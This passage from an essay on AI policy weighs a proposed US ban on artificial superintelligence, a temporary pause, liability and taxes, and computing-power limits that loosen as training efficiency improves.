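The first trait would also cover much of the AI that Carlsmith hopes to use for safety research, since a system that can automate alignment research can probably automate other AI research too. The legal limit would then fall below the usefulness threshold for that job, and the law would rule out the middle region even if the systems in it were perfectly safe.

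For other jobs, the ban could open a middle region. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs. A company with a modest drug-research assistant would no longer have to compete with a rival's more capable assistant if the ban covered it. The modest assistant would have the same performance tax, in Leike's sense, but no American competitor could legally take advantage of it. Foreign competitors still could, and Roll Call reports that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards such an agreement.

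A permanent ban presupposes the either-or view for every system above the line, because it treats no safeguard as good enough. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus says the proposal goes too far. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. A pause leaves open the possibility that someone will find a safe design. The charters presuppose the middle-region view, because the department would have to identify advanced systems that were safe enough to allow.

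Taxes on unsafe systems, discounts for passing an audit and legal liability for harm all assume the price view. They let a developer keep any system whose benefits justify its costs, and they encourage the developer to look for cheaper safeguards. But they work only if a safer version exists and the developer expects to still exist when it has to pay. Aguirre's proposal combines strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent with fixed caps on computing power.

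A legal limit can also loosen as technology improves, even if nobody amends the law. The limit of 10²⁵ training operations is convenient because officials can count operations much more easily than they can measure danger. But if the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a system that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in two years. A slightly more efficient version with the same abilities would then fall below the limit.
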